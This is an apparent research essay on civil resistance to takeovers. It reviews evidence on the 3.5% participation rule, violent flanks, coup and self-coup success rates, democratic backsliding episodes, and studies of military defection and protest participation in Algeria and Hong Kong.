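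Crowds of that size are hard to count. Chenoweth's team estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million Americans, or about 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of the population, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump on 14 June 2025, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. The range is that wide even with modern methods and plentiful news coverage, so estimates for protests held under censorship decades ago are unlikely to be accurate to half a percentage point.

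Chenoweth withdrew the strongest version of the rule in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). Bahrain's nonviolent movement of 2011–14 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine also lists a movement that failed after passing the threshold in Brunei, where a revolt broke out in 1962. Both countries were small monarchies with strong foreign protectors, Saudi Arabia for Bahrain and Britain for Brunei, so their rulers depended less on their own people.

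Chenoweth now calls the rule a tendency and a rule of thumb, and adds that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. Reaching the threshold does not guarantee success. Chenoweth thinks momentum, organisation and strategic leadership are probably as important as a large turnout and often come before it.

Few campaigns have ever reached the 3.5 per cent threshold, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that such campaigns always succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that eighteen campaigns reached it. If campaigns of that size really failed 15 per cent of the time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all eighteen succeeded. With two failures among the eighteen, the success rate is 89 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 65 to 99 per cent.

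Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the campaigns were independent. The successes include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution, Estonia's Singing Revolution and the fall of communism in Albania, which all took place while communist rule was collapsing across eastern Europe, so they may be closer to one observation than to three independent ones.

Success may also attract crowds. If cautious people join last, as in Granovetter's model, a movement may peak after the regime has begun to give way. East Germany's Monday demonstrations peaked nearly three weeks after the ruling party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that they recorded each campaign only in its peak year, which left out the order of events and limited them to tentative causal claims.

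The rule may also be less reliable now that organisers know about it. The people in the historical crowds were not trying to reach 3.5 per cent, and their organisers had often spent years building support. Organisers who aim for the number today may reach it through a well-advertised day of protest, with much less support behind it. Chenoweth has warned that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once movements try to satisfy it.

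### Violent flanks

About 40 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's 2020 count had a violent flank, meaning a minority that fought the police, attacked opponents or took up arms. The share was between 30 and 35 per cent from the 1970s until 2010, and rose above half in the following decade. Chenoweth argues that these flanks reduce a movement's chances of success, because they give the government an excuse for indiscriminate repression and make it harder to present protesters as innocent victims. For this reason, governments sometimes send in agents to provoke violence.

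Alexei Anisin objected in 2020 that the dataset's division into violent and nonviolent campaigns hides the role of stones, sticks and burning cars in some successful revolutions. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley have likewise argued that riots accompanied many transitions to democracy. The two sides have moved closer on this point. The Commons Library quotes Chenoweth's later finding that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances, while unarmed collective violence has "more ambiguous effects".

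Benjamin Case argued from American data that violent protest does not necessarily drive people away from a movement, and that rioting can make participants feel more powerful. Martin (2022) replied in *Towards strategic rioting?*, questioning whether a peaceful demonstration in the United States counts as nonviolent action. An authorised march may be closer to ordinary politics than to a strike, so evidence that riots achieve more than marches would not show that riots achieve more than organised noncooperation.

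It is also unclear whether violent flanks cause movements to fail. Protesters are more likely to fight back when police attack them, and movements that face brutal police are more likely to lose anyway, so violent flanks could be correlated with failure even if they did no harm. If a desperate movement becomes violent enough, researchers may reclassify the whole campaign as violent, and its failure then lowers the recorded success rate of violent campaigns.

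Mark Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) uses his own dataset of revolutions since the start of the twentieth century. He focused on where they took place and what they demanded, more than on whether they were violent. He argued that revolution has largely moved from the countryside to the cities. A crowd in the capital is close enough to the government to paralyse it, but also close enough to be repressed, and its best protection is its size. On this account, unarmed campaigns owe much of their success to the concentration of people and power in the same place, and less to nonviolence itself. Beissinger also argued that urban movements often bring together people who agree on little except removing the ruler, which makes it harder for them to govern afterwards.

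### The decline since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns have become more common but less successful. Chenoweth counted 96 that began between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the previous decade. Their success rate fell from 65 per cent in the 1990s to under 34 per cent after 2010, a figure Harvard Magazine still gave in 2025. Armed campaigns did even worse, succeeding 8 per cent of the time, so the relative advantage of nonviolence grew.

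Harvard's Ash Center gives a much bleaker figure in its description of the Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs: about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. The two figures probably count different things. Chenoweth's covers campaigns to remove a government or win a territory, and counts a campaign as a success if it does so, even if another dictator follows. The Ash Center's covers movements that wanted democracy, and may count them as defeated if they didn't achieve it. Egypt's 2011 uprising, for example, removed President Hosni Mubarak, but the army was ruling again within three years.

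A rough calculation shows that the figures are compatible. If 34 per cent of movements remove their ruler and three in ten of those then establish a democracy, about 10 per cent succeed by the stricter standard. The Ash Center may also include movements for fair elections that never tried to bring down a government, and may count partial successes as defeats. Since it does not define defeat or list the cases, the figure of under 34 per cent better indicates how often movements remove rulers.

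Chenoweth argued in 2020 that the movements were mostly responsible for the decline. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it involved only 1.3 per cent. Movements also relied too much on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a ruler than a general strike. Social media let them gather a crowd in days without first building an organisation that could plan, negotiate or keep people involved after the first arrests. The police could use the same platforms to identify organisers.

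*The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023), a graduate student's paper, tested part of this account by comparing campaigns from 1945–99 with those from 2000–13. Later campaigns mobilised fewer people and used their leverage over opponents less effectively. But the data end in 2013, before most of the decline, and contain too little about social media to test the effect of digital organising.

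The rival explanation is that governments have become better at defeating opponents. In 2020 Chenoweth accepted that rulers were learning, but found little support in the historical record for explanations based on stronger regimes or on the United States' retreat from promoting democracy. Regimes that look unshakeable have often fallen, as Omar al-Bashir's did in Sudan in 2019. By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to governments' tactics. According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth thinks autocrats now train soldiers not to sympathise with protesters, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and share intelligence and troops with each other. Defections, especially from the security forces, have become rarer.

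Armed rebellions have also become less successful, which supports this second explanation. Poor digital organising can hardly explain why guerrillas lose more often, but stronger states and better-connected autocrats could explain both trends. Repression may also be why crowds are smaller, since surveillance and early arrests keep people at home. The growing number of campaigns could also have lowered the average success rate, if social media made it easier to start movements that had little chance. Chenoweth considered such a statistical effect and doubted it, because armed campaigns were becoming less successful even as they became fewer.

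### Defending a democracy

Carrington found that revolutionary civil resistance is unlikely in democracies, so the data contain few cases of people defending a democracy. Chenoweth has also cautioned that the findings may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals.

A quick defence, like the one in Seoul in 2024, may not count as a campaign at all. A researcher could record the later effort to remove President Yoon as a campaign, but its success would not show whether civilians helped stop the decree on the first night. The 3.5% rule is no use in an emergency that lasts a few hours. In South Korea it would require about 1.8 million people at a single event, and nobody could have assembled that many before the decree ended.

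The success rates of these campaigns could therefore be too low for a country facing a takeover, because its institutions may still be working and its soldiers undecided. They could also be too high, because its citizens may have very little time and many of them may have voted for the usurper.

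## Statistics on coups, self-coups and gradual power grabs

The campaign data mostly cover movements that set out to remove a sitting government. Other researchers have counted takeovers, whether or not anybody resisted them. Their counts give a rough idea of how often takeovers succeed but are less informative about whether the public can stop one.

### How often takeovers succeed

About half of coup attempts succeed, but self-coups succeed much more often. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which covers coups since the Second World War and records who led them and what they wanted. Chin and Wright later worked on a separate dataset of self-coups. In an Asia Times article shortly after Yoon's decree, they reported that it contained 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, of which more than four in five succeeded.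 A third of the attempts took place in the decade before the article. Since the end of the Cold War, self-coups have replaced coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown.

A sitting leader already commands the army and civil service, and seldom gives the public a signal as clear as a declaration of martial law. Chin and Wright found that only a quarter of self-coups in democracies involved an emergency declaration, and about a fifth of the leaders suspended or annulled the constitution. Over half of the attempts targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40 per cent aimed to undermine an election or keep the winner out of office.

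When self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party leaders defect. Chin and Wright wrote that large crowds can make officers nervous enough to defect, but gave no estimate of how often this happens. Only one leader, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in office for more than a year after his self-coup failed, and he had to accept an early election in 1996 in which he could not stand.

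### What counts as an attempt

These rates depend on which events researchers count as attempts. Chin and Wright count only concrete, observable and illegal actions, so they include Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 American election but leave out Evo Morales's extension of presidential term limits in Bolivia in 2017, because the procedure was constitutional.

With so few cases, a handful of missing failures would change the success rate considerably. If more than four in five of the 46 attempts succeeded, at most nine failed. Finding ten more failed attempts, quietly stopped by generals or party leaders, would reduce the success rate from about 80 per cent to 66 per cent. Such attempts are easy to miss because they may leave only rumours, whereas a successful self-coup leaves a closed parliament or a cancelled election.

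The same problem affects ordinary coups. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois separates realised coups, unrealised coups and conspiracies. If a list contained 50 of each, the success rate would fall from a half to a third if the conspiracies were counted. Researchers also keep finding events that others overlooked. One update of the Cline Center's data added 67 events, 47 of which were found by checking the Colpus dataset.

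*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) defines the leader's aim more narrowly. It counts "autocoups", in which a leader, including one in an autocracy, stays beyond his constitutional term by unconstitutional means. There were 83 between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77 per cent) succeeded. Few of the self-coups on Chin and Wright's list involved term limits, so the two lists cover rather different events, but both suggest that leaders who break the law to keep power usually succeed. Goldsmith drew his longer list of 147 self-coups from eight datasets and original research, and found large discrepancies between the existing sources.

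Zhu also found that countries' democracy scores fell after autocoups and were still down two years later. After ordinary coups, scores fell sharply but typically returned to their earlier level within two years. Where the country was already a dictatorship, that only meant returning to a low score, but the comparison suggests that democracy is less likely to recover on its own after an autocoup.

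### Protest as a trigger of coups

Most statistical studies of protest and coups have tested whether protest makes a coup more likely, and they generally find that it does. Johnson and Thyne studied 403 coup attempts in 150 countries between 1951 and 2005. According to Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, they found that protest near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250 per cent, while protest elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protest raised the likelihood by nearly 75 per cent and violent protest by 13 per cent.

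In a country that would otherwise have a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt in a given year, protest near the capital would raise that chance to about 14 per cent, nonviolent protest to 7 per cent, and violent protest to 4.5 per cent. The Digest concluded that nonviolence is nearly six times more effective than violence at bringing about change. That ratio compares the increases in risk, but the resulting risks, 7 and 4.5 per cent, are much closer together. The figures also measure coup attempts, which the protesters may have strongly opposed.

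Mass protests might turn a usurper's commanders against him, but they can also help plotters time a coup against an elected government, as they did in Egypt in 2013.

The type of protest matters too, at least in wartime. *Grist to the mill of subversion* (Gläßel, González and Scharpf, 2020) examined countries fighting insurgencies between 1950 and 2005. It used 1,056 country-years of data to estimate how the numbers of strikes, demonstrations, riots and guerrilla attacks were each related to the risk of a coup attempt, adjusting for economic growth, military funding and other factors. As the number of strikes in a year rose from zero to five, the estimated risk rose from 6.7 to 46.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure is 13.4 to 81.3 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

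Demonstrations and riots had no statistically significant effect. In the model behind those percentages, each extra strike multiplied the odds of a coup attempt by about 1.65, and each extra demonstration by about 1.07. The margin of error for demonstrations includes both no effect and a modest one.

Gläßel and colleagues attributed the difference to how officers and business owners react. Officers fighting guerrillas tend to see any peaceful protest as a sign that the enemy is winning over the population. Business owners worry less about subversion, but strikes cost them money, so they become willing to support a military government that will end the strikes. In Argentina, officers and business leaders worked closely before the 1976 coup. In Venezuela in the mid-1960s, the insurgents failed to mobilise the working class, business leaders did not encourage the army, and the officers did not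 attempt a coup.

Gläßel and colleagues checked whether the strikes were a response to the coups by looking at the ten weeks before and after coup attempts between 1990 and 2017. Strikes increased before the attempts and stayed low afterwards. Demonstrations occurred more often in reaction to coup attempts, which confirms that people do take to the streets against them. In peacetime, strikes were no more closely linked to coups than other kinds of protest were.

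A general strike puts more pressure on a ruler than a demonstration does, but the wartime findings suggest that using one against an elected government is risky, because the government may lose the support of business as well as the army. The findings do not apply directly to a strike against a coup that has already begun, since the study looked only at what made coup attempts more likely.

Protest can also come before a self-coup. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026), a policy brief on research by Djuve and Knutsen, reports results for 173 countries from 1900 to 2019. The chance that a country's rulers would change the regime in a given year was normally under 2 per cent, but between 3 and 5 per cent if there had been mass mobilisation the year before. Such changes include self-coups, but also reforms in which rulers give up some power to avoid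 a revolution. Nonviolent movements preceded changes that made the regime more democratic as well as changes that did not. Violent movements preceded only the second kind, perhaps because violence unites the elite and gives the leader an excuse for repression. Kiflemariam and Knutsen caution that the result for violent movements is less robust.

### What mobilisation changes after a coup

According to Dahl and Gleditsch's *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*, a country is about as likely to become more democratic after a coup as less. They argue that public mobilisation helps determine which way it goes. A coup attempt reveals that the elite is divided, and whoever is in charge afterwards has reason to fear another one. If crowds are in the streets, offering elections may be the safest way to win support, but without crowds the new ruler can concentrate on purging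 rivals.

To test this, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, used the exact dates of coups, protests and institutional changes, because yearly totals don't show which came first. They allowed the effects of each event to fade gradually. They found that mobilisation's effect on democratic change almost doubled when there was also a coup. Without mobilisation, successful coups tended to make countries more autocratic, while failed coups did not do so systematically.

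The main example is Portugal. The officers who overthrew its dictatorship in April 1974 did not set out to create a democracy, and many people feared that they would install a Marxist regime. Huge crowds came out to celebrate the coup, and in 1975 anti-communist rallies strengthened the moderates within the army. But coups do not often coincide with mass mobilisation. Only 13 per cent happened in the same calendar year as mass mobilisation, though about 40 per cent happened within a four-year window of it. As in the campaign data, large crowds may partly be a response to signs that change is coming.

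More recent work suggests that these effects were largely limited to one period. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) estimate how the effect of mobilisation changed between 1900 and 2019. Mobilisation made transitions to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, most strongly in the late 1990s, but had no detectable effect before or after. Its effect on coup attempts faded in the 1990s. Johnson and Thyne's data end in 2005, so their estimates may describe the Cold War better than the present.

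Dahl and colleagues studied how countries become democracies. They did not examine whether mobilisation stops democracies from breaking down, so the finding is less discouraging for defenders of a democracy than it first appears.

### How often gradual power grabs fail

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political institutions. When a country's rating falls substantially, V-Dem records an episode of autocratisation. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 countries in such an episode in 2025. Recent episodes in democracies are often gradual power grabs, but the category also includes coups and, in the historical data, foreign occupations.

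Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, in a 2025 brief for the V-Dem Institute, counted 99 episodes of democratic decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them. Only nine countries stopped the decline before democracy broke down, eight of them in the last thirty years. However, 46 per cent of the episodes ended in what V-Dem calls a U-turn, meaning the country lost its democracy and then began to recover it, on average within five years of the start of the decline.

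Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, count a recovery only if the fall and the rise in democracy are both substantial, the rise begins within five years of the end of the fall, and the two are linked, for example because the decline provoked the opposition into organising. Counting episodes in autocracies as well, they found that 48 per cent of all episodes since 1900 turned around, and 70 per cent of those in the last thirty years. About 93 per cent of the turnarounds restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. Nord (2025) later put the overall share at 52 per cent, or 102 of 198 episodes.

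Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that these figures are much too hopeful. In 36 of the 68 U-turns that returned a country to roughly its earlier level, the country was not a democracy at the start or the end. Of the U-turns that have restored democracy since 1994, nearly 90 per cent did not maintain the restored level for five years. The two exceptions, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

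Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, started from a different list, of 25 countries where elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990, and found that only four had reversed the decline. The estimates differ mainly because they ask different questions:

| Source | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nord | All episodes of autocratisation, 1900–2023 | 52% turned around |
| V-Dem Institute | Episodes that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | 46% turned around after democracy broke down |
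| Somer and McCoy | Countries with democratic backsliding since 1990 | 4 of 25 reversed the decline |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Turnarounds that restored democracy since 1994 | About 10% lasted five years |

The measured risk of collapse also depends on how large a decline must be to count as an episode. Kaufman (2025) notes that studies of democratic collapse leave out a much larger number of backsliding episodes that do not end in collapse. If researchers counted every small decline, democracies would appear to survive far more often. V-Dem counts only substantial declines, so its 80 per cent figure is not the risk a democracy faces when a leader first weakens a court.

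Nord and Lindberg noted that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its previous level after an episode lasting more than a decade. This may be the most useful finding for a citizen deciding whether to resist. Early resistance probably helps, but the pattern would also appear if weak leaders fell sooner regardless of what their opponents did.

### Protest, elections and courts

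No one has worked out what share of these recoveries protest caused. Nord and Lindberg considered it important in many of them, alongside independent courts, united oppositions and foreign support. They quantified only electoral integrity, meaning honest elections run by an independent authority, which mattered in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Where democracy did not break down, voters had typically removed the leader, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. Legislatures could do very little once the decline had started.

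Arguments for protest often rely on lists of successes. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* describes research on eight countries that reversed a democratic decline, including South Korea, Zambia and Slovenia. Mass mobilisation was one of five elements that appeared to help. But a study of recoveries alone cannot show that mobilisation caused them, because countries that failed to recover may have had just as much of it.

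Jennifer McCoy and three colleagues studied 15 countries and noted in Good Authority's *U.S. democracy is under attack. Here are some lessons for democracy's defenders* that the governments of Nicaragua and Venezuela survived massive peaceful protests by cracking down. They concluded that protest can work but is not enough to sustain a democratic recovery. It works best when it is broad, peaceful and tied to a specific demand, as in Israel in 2023, when the government backed away from a drastic overhaul of the courts. Much of its influence is indirect. In Moldova and Malawi, civic activism gave judges confidence that the public would support them if they enforced constitutional limits on the executive.

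If protest works by encouraging judges and politicians, crediting a recovery to either the protest or the court is partly artificial. The court may have needed public support to act, and protest would have achieved little if the leader had already replaced the judges. Acting early may matter so much in gradual power grabs because there are still independent institutions for the public to support.

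The political scientist Laura Gamboa argued in *Resisting Backsliding* (2022) that an opposition's choice of methods can protect democratic institutions or help a leader destroy them. She mainly compares Venezuela under Hugo Chávez with Colombia under Álvaro Uribe. Chávez's opponents backed a coup in 2002, then shut down the oil industry for two months, and boycotted the 2005 legislative elections. Chávez purged their allies from the army and the state oil company, and the boycott left them without seats in the legislature. Uribe's opponents worked mainly through elections, Congress and the courts. In 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked the referendum that could have allowed him a third term.

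Gamboa argues that strikes and mass protests are most dangerous to an opposition when they aim to force an elected leader out before his term ends, and safer when they have a limited aim, such as stopping a particular law. According to Nord and Lindberg, a study by Cleary and Öztürk found that attempts to remove such leaders by irregular means are the most likely to end in democratic breakdown, which supports part of this argument. But oppositions may turn to desperate methods because they are already losing. Chávez also had more control over his country's institutions than Uribe did, so tactics are unlikely to explain the whole difference in outcome.

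Crowds can support the leader too. Hellmeier and Bernhard (2022) used expert ratings to measure mobilisation for democracy and mobilisation for autocracy separately. Pro-democratic mobilisation was good for democracy, as earlier research had found, while pro-autocratic mobilisation harmed it and made democratisation less likely. A study that combines the two will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of pro-democratic protest. It will also miss that a leader can defend a power grab by bringing his own supporters onto the streets.

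### Takeovers that nobody attempted

These datasets all leave out leaders who considered seizing power but decided against it because they expected resistance. The omission is serious because leaders choose when to try. Chin and Wright remarked that a president who attempts a self-coup presumably thinks he has a good chance, and they found it very unusual that Yoon had acted without securing his own party's leaders. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* similarly argues that the rarity and high success rate of ordinary coups suggest that plotters wait until they are likely to win.

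An invented example shows how this distorts the figures. Suppose 100 presidents would like to seize power. In 50 countries the public and the army are known to be ready to resist, and a self-coup would have a 20 per cent chance of success. In the other 50 it would have a 90 per cent chance. If all 100 presidents tried, 55 would succeed. If only those with better-than-even odds try, 50 will try and 45 will succeed. A researcher would record a success rate of 90 per cent and might conclude that resistance is nearly useless, when the threat of it had prevented 50 attempts, ten of which would have succeeded.

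The omission biases the estimates in two ways. The success rate of recorded attempts is higher than it would be if every tempted leader tried, and readiness to resist appears less useful than it is, because the countries where it helps most have few attempts or none. The recorded failures are also unusual, since they often involve a leader who misjudged his chances. Researchers can therefore learn most from them about resistance that leaders find hard to predict, and least about a well-known national habit of resisting.

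However, resistance can't be credited with every year that passes without a takeover attempt. Nord and Lindberg found that 54 per cent of democracies had experienced no backsliding since 1994. Some of their leaders may have feared the public, but others may have feared the courts or the army, or not wanted to stay beyond their term. Resistance may also change the form of a takeover without preventing it. A president who expects crowds to oppose a self-coup may instead weaken the courts one law at a time, and the lack of a self-coup would then make the public look more effective than it was.

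Researchers can try to correct for this by modelling the decision to attempt a takeover together with its outcome. An earlier version of Zhu's thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, did so for coups and found that the expected chance of success significantly affected whether plotters tried. But the model has to estimate those expectations from factors such as the type of regime. Trials after a failed coup sometimes reveal what the plotters thought the public would do, but leaders who decided not to try have good reason to keep quiet about it.

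## Studies of soldiers, protesters and voters

Counts of campaigns and takeovers show how these ended, but not why a conscript refused to fire or a student stayed at home. To find out, researchers have compared armies that received similar orders, questioned soldiers during protests, and run experiments on protesters and voters.

### When armies refuse

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, compared how armies behave in what they call the "dictator's endgame", when a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that an authoritarian ruler leave, the police cannot contain it, and the ruler turns to the army. The generals can repress the protesters with large-scale violence, shift their loyalty, or stage a coup. They may shift their loyalty openly, as when Tunisian soldiers posed for photographs with demonstrators in 2011, or by keeping troops in barracks, as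 East Germany's army did in 1989.

The study found 40 endgames between 1946 and 2014. The army repressed the protests in 19, shifted its loyalty in 15 and staged a coup in six, so generals abandoned the ruler about half the time. Loyalty shifts had become rare by the end of the period, with only one, in Tunisia, among the eight endgames from 2011 onwards.

The data allow a rough comparison of the armies that obeyed with those that did not:

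| Situation before the order | Armies that repressed |
|---|---|
| Ruler had stacked the army with loyalists | 11 of 17 |
| Ruler had not | 8 of 23 |
| Army had a record of serious abuses | 14 of 25 |
| Army had no such record | 5 of 15 |
| Ruler had a rival force to balance the army | 12 of 28 |
| Ruler had no such force | 7 of 12 |
| Protesters came from many parts of society | 15 of 34 |
| Protesters came from a narrow group | 4 of 6 |

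Stacking means filling the army, or its key posts, with people from the ruler's own ethnic group, sect or region. This gives soldiers less in common with the crowd and makes the officers' survival depend on the ruler's. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited Sunni soldiers from abroad to control a mostly Shia population, and they put down the protests of 2011. Rival forces seem to protect a ruler less well, perhaps because the regular army resents them. Five of the six coups took place in countries with a rival force.

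Generals who have tortured or killed for a ruler have reason to fear a trial if he falls. This fear probably influences the high command more than a single battalion, because only the high command can expect its decision to determine whether the ruler survives. Argentina's army was an exception, because it had waged a "dirty war" against its own citizens but gave up power without a crackdown after losing the Falklands War in 1982.

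Pay and privilege also matter, at least for generals. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, in *The “dictator’s endgame”*, studied Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989, and concluded that generals defend a ruler when their safety and income depend on his staying in office. The German research institute GIGA adds, in its summary of the project, that the rulers who fell had failed to make credible promises of reward and threats of punishment. A ruler's promise of future pay is worth little if he may be gone in a week, so even bought loyalty depends partly on who the generals think will win.

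Croissant and colleagues concluded that a movement's diversity does not predict the army's response, because most movements were diverse whether the army fired or not. But only six movements were narrow, so the comparison could reveal only a very large effect. The other comparisons are also weak. For example, military regimes used repression in nine of 12 cases, but their armies are also likely to have a record of abuses, and 40 cases are too few to separate the two influences.

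Zoltan Barany and Sharon Erickson Nepstad reached overlapping conclusions from detailed case comparisons. In *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), Barany gave most weight to the army's internal cohesion, but also considered whether it relied on conscripts and how well the regime treated it. In *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011), Nepstad paid more attention to what protesters do. In later work on the Arab uprisings of 2011, she argued that troops are more likely to stay loyal if they benefit from the regime and think it strong enough to survive, and that they judge its strength partly by whether foreign powers support it.

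### What Algerian soldiers expected

Comparing whole armies shows what the generals decided, but little about what their subordinates thought. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, heard from soldiers directly during the Hirak, a peaceful movement that filled Algeria's streets every Friday from February 2019 until the pandemic. It began when President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, almost fully paralysed by a stroke, sought a fifth term. Bouteflika resigned in April after the army chief called for his removal, but the protests continued against the generals behind him. The army never fired on the crowds, although it had killed hundreds of people in 1988.

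An in-person survey of soldiers would have been dangerous, so Grewal advertised an academic survey on Facebook. Nearly 4,000 people who completed it claimed military experience. Grewal removed those who could not say whether a sergeant outranks a corporal and those who gave inconsistent answers, such as conscripts who claimed to be officers. Of the remaining 2,235 people, a third were still serving and only 70 were senior officers.

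Of the soldiers asked whether the military would obey an order to repress the protesters, 73.5 per cent expected it to refuse and 10.5 per cent expected it to obey. The question was about "the military" because few soldiers could safely admit that they themselves would disobey, or that they would shoot. This wording also fits the theory that each unit acts on what it expects the others to do.

Respondents who thought the protests entirely nonviolent were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint. Among senior officers, the difference was about 35 points. That estimate is uncertain because about 85 per cent of the whole sample thought the protests entirely nonviolent, so if the senior officers were typical, only about ten of them thought otherwise. Causation may also run the other way, because an officer who already favours a crackdown may be more likely to call a crowd violent.

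Grewal's experiment is better evidence of cause because it randomly assigned respondents to read one of several short factual reminders, or nothing, before answering. One reminder quoted the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers. It made conscripts about 10 points more likely to expect restraint, but volunteers about 8 points less likely. Grewal suggests that the chant reminded conscripts how similar they were to the protesters, and volunteers how different.

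Another reminder, of an opposition call for democratic control of the armed forces, made officers more likely to expect repression but did not affect ordinary soldiers, who had few privileges to lose. The demand that would secure a lasting democracy may therefore frighten the officers whose restraint a movement needs. A reminder that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, had expressed concern about the protests reduced expectations of restraint by about 7 points, while a reminder that the United Nations had welcomed the protests had no effect.

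Conscription on its own made no difference, contrary to Barany and much other research. Grewal attributes this to the survey missing the poorest conscripts, who have no internet access and may be the most likely to desert. Conscription may also influence protesters. In another experiment during the Hirak, Cebul and Grewal (2022) reminded Algerians that their army consisted largely of conscripts (*Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*). The reminder made participants less likely to expect repression and, as a result, more willing to protest.

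Brookings' *Algeria's Uprising* (2019) surveyed more than 9,000 Algerians, including 1,700 military personnel. It found that soldiers and junior officers largely shared the protesters' demands, while senior officers were more resistant. Generals in that position may refrain from using force against protesters because they doubt their soldiers would obey. However, Grewal warns against calling the army's restraint a defection. The regime ignored most of the protesters' demands, pushed through its own elections and constitution, and left the police to arrest hundreds of activists.

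### Does defection decide the outcome?

Many scholars treat defection as the turning point in an uprising. Grewal reports that Chenoweth and Stephan's book found that major defections by the security forces made mass uprisings 60 per cent more likely to succeed. The opposing view is that soldiers defect because the movement is already winning, which would make defection more a sign of victory than its cause. That would follow from Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers try to end up on the winning side.

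The endgames offer some support for both views. Rulers lost office within a year in 13 of the 15 cases in which the army shifted its loyalty, but also in 12 of the 19 in which it used force. If loyalty shifts made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in eight. Five years later, the country was a democracy in 12 of the 15 cases after a loyalty shift but in only five of the 19 after repression, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. However, several of the loyalty shifts took place during the collapse of communism, when democracy had unusually good prospects anyway.

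Cooperation may still have mattered in the cases of the 12 rulers who fell despite repression. Croissant and colleagues recorded only the army's initial reaction, and found that these rulers mostly fell because of pressure from within their own coalition. In Venezuela in 1958, part of the army attacked the crowds, but mutinies followed and the dictator fled. In Poland in 1970, the army crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, and the party leader's colleagues then removed him. In Thailand in 1973 and 1992, the king intervened after soldiers had killed protesters. Generals who obey the first order can therefore keep a ruler in power briefly, but his allies may still remove him.

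Armies that rulers had filled with their kinsmen long before protests began repressed protesters nearly twice as often as other armies did. If soldiers only followed the side they expected to win, it should have mattered little who had been recruited years earlier. Expectations alone therefore probably do not determine what an army does, although rulers may also stack their armies where they expect the most dangerous opposition.

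The two views are also compatible, because a movement's strength can cause defections that then help it win. To learn how much strength and defection each contributed, a researcher has to know which came first, and a table of outcomes doesn't show that.

Croissant and colleagues also excluded campaigns that met less than medium-scale repression, because they wanted cases in which the police had already tried and failed to stop the campaign. This leaves out rulers who gave way because they did not trust the army enough to call on it, so the study may miss some of the cases in which the prospect of defection mattered most.

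### Marching with strangers

The threshold models assume that people become more willing to join a protest as they expect more others to join. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption in Hong Kong, where opponents of Beijing's rule marched every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. The 2003 march drew about half a million people and led the government to withdraw a national security bill.

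A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go. They also asked the students to guess what share of the others in the study planned to go, and paid a small bonus for accuracy. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17 per cent. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed every stage.

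The same news should have opposite effects on people who had underestimated the march's popularity, guessing 5 per cent for example, and people who had overestimated it, guessing 40 per cent. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately, since an overall average could have hidden both effects.

Among the 873 students who had guessed too low, the news raised their estimate of how many fellow students would march by about 4.5 percentage points and lowered their own attendance by 2.1 points. Among the 361 who had guessed too high, it lowered the estimate by about 9.5 points and raised attendance by 6.4 points. In both groups, students were less likely to march when they expected more of their fellow students to march.

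These percentages are based on only 37 marchers, 3 per cent of the students. A bookseller whom the mainland authorities had earlier detained was due to lead the march but withdrew that morning out of fear for his safety, which may have kept people away. Of the students who had guessed too low, 10 of the 288 who were not told the true figure marched, compared with 8 of the 585 who were told. Of those who had guessed too high, 1 of the 113 who were not told marched, compared with 18 of the 248 who were told. The first difference is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The second is statistically much stronger, but it would shrink noticeably if three more of the 113 had marched.

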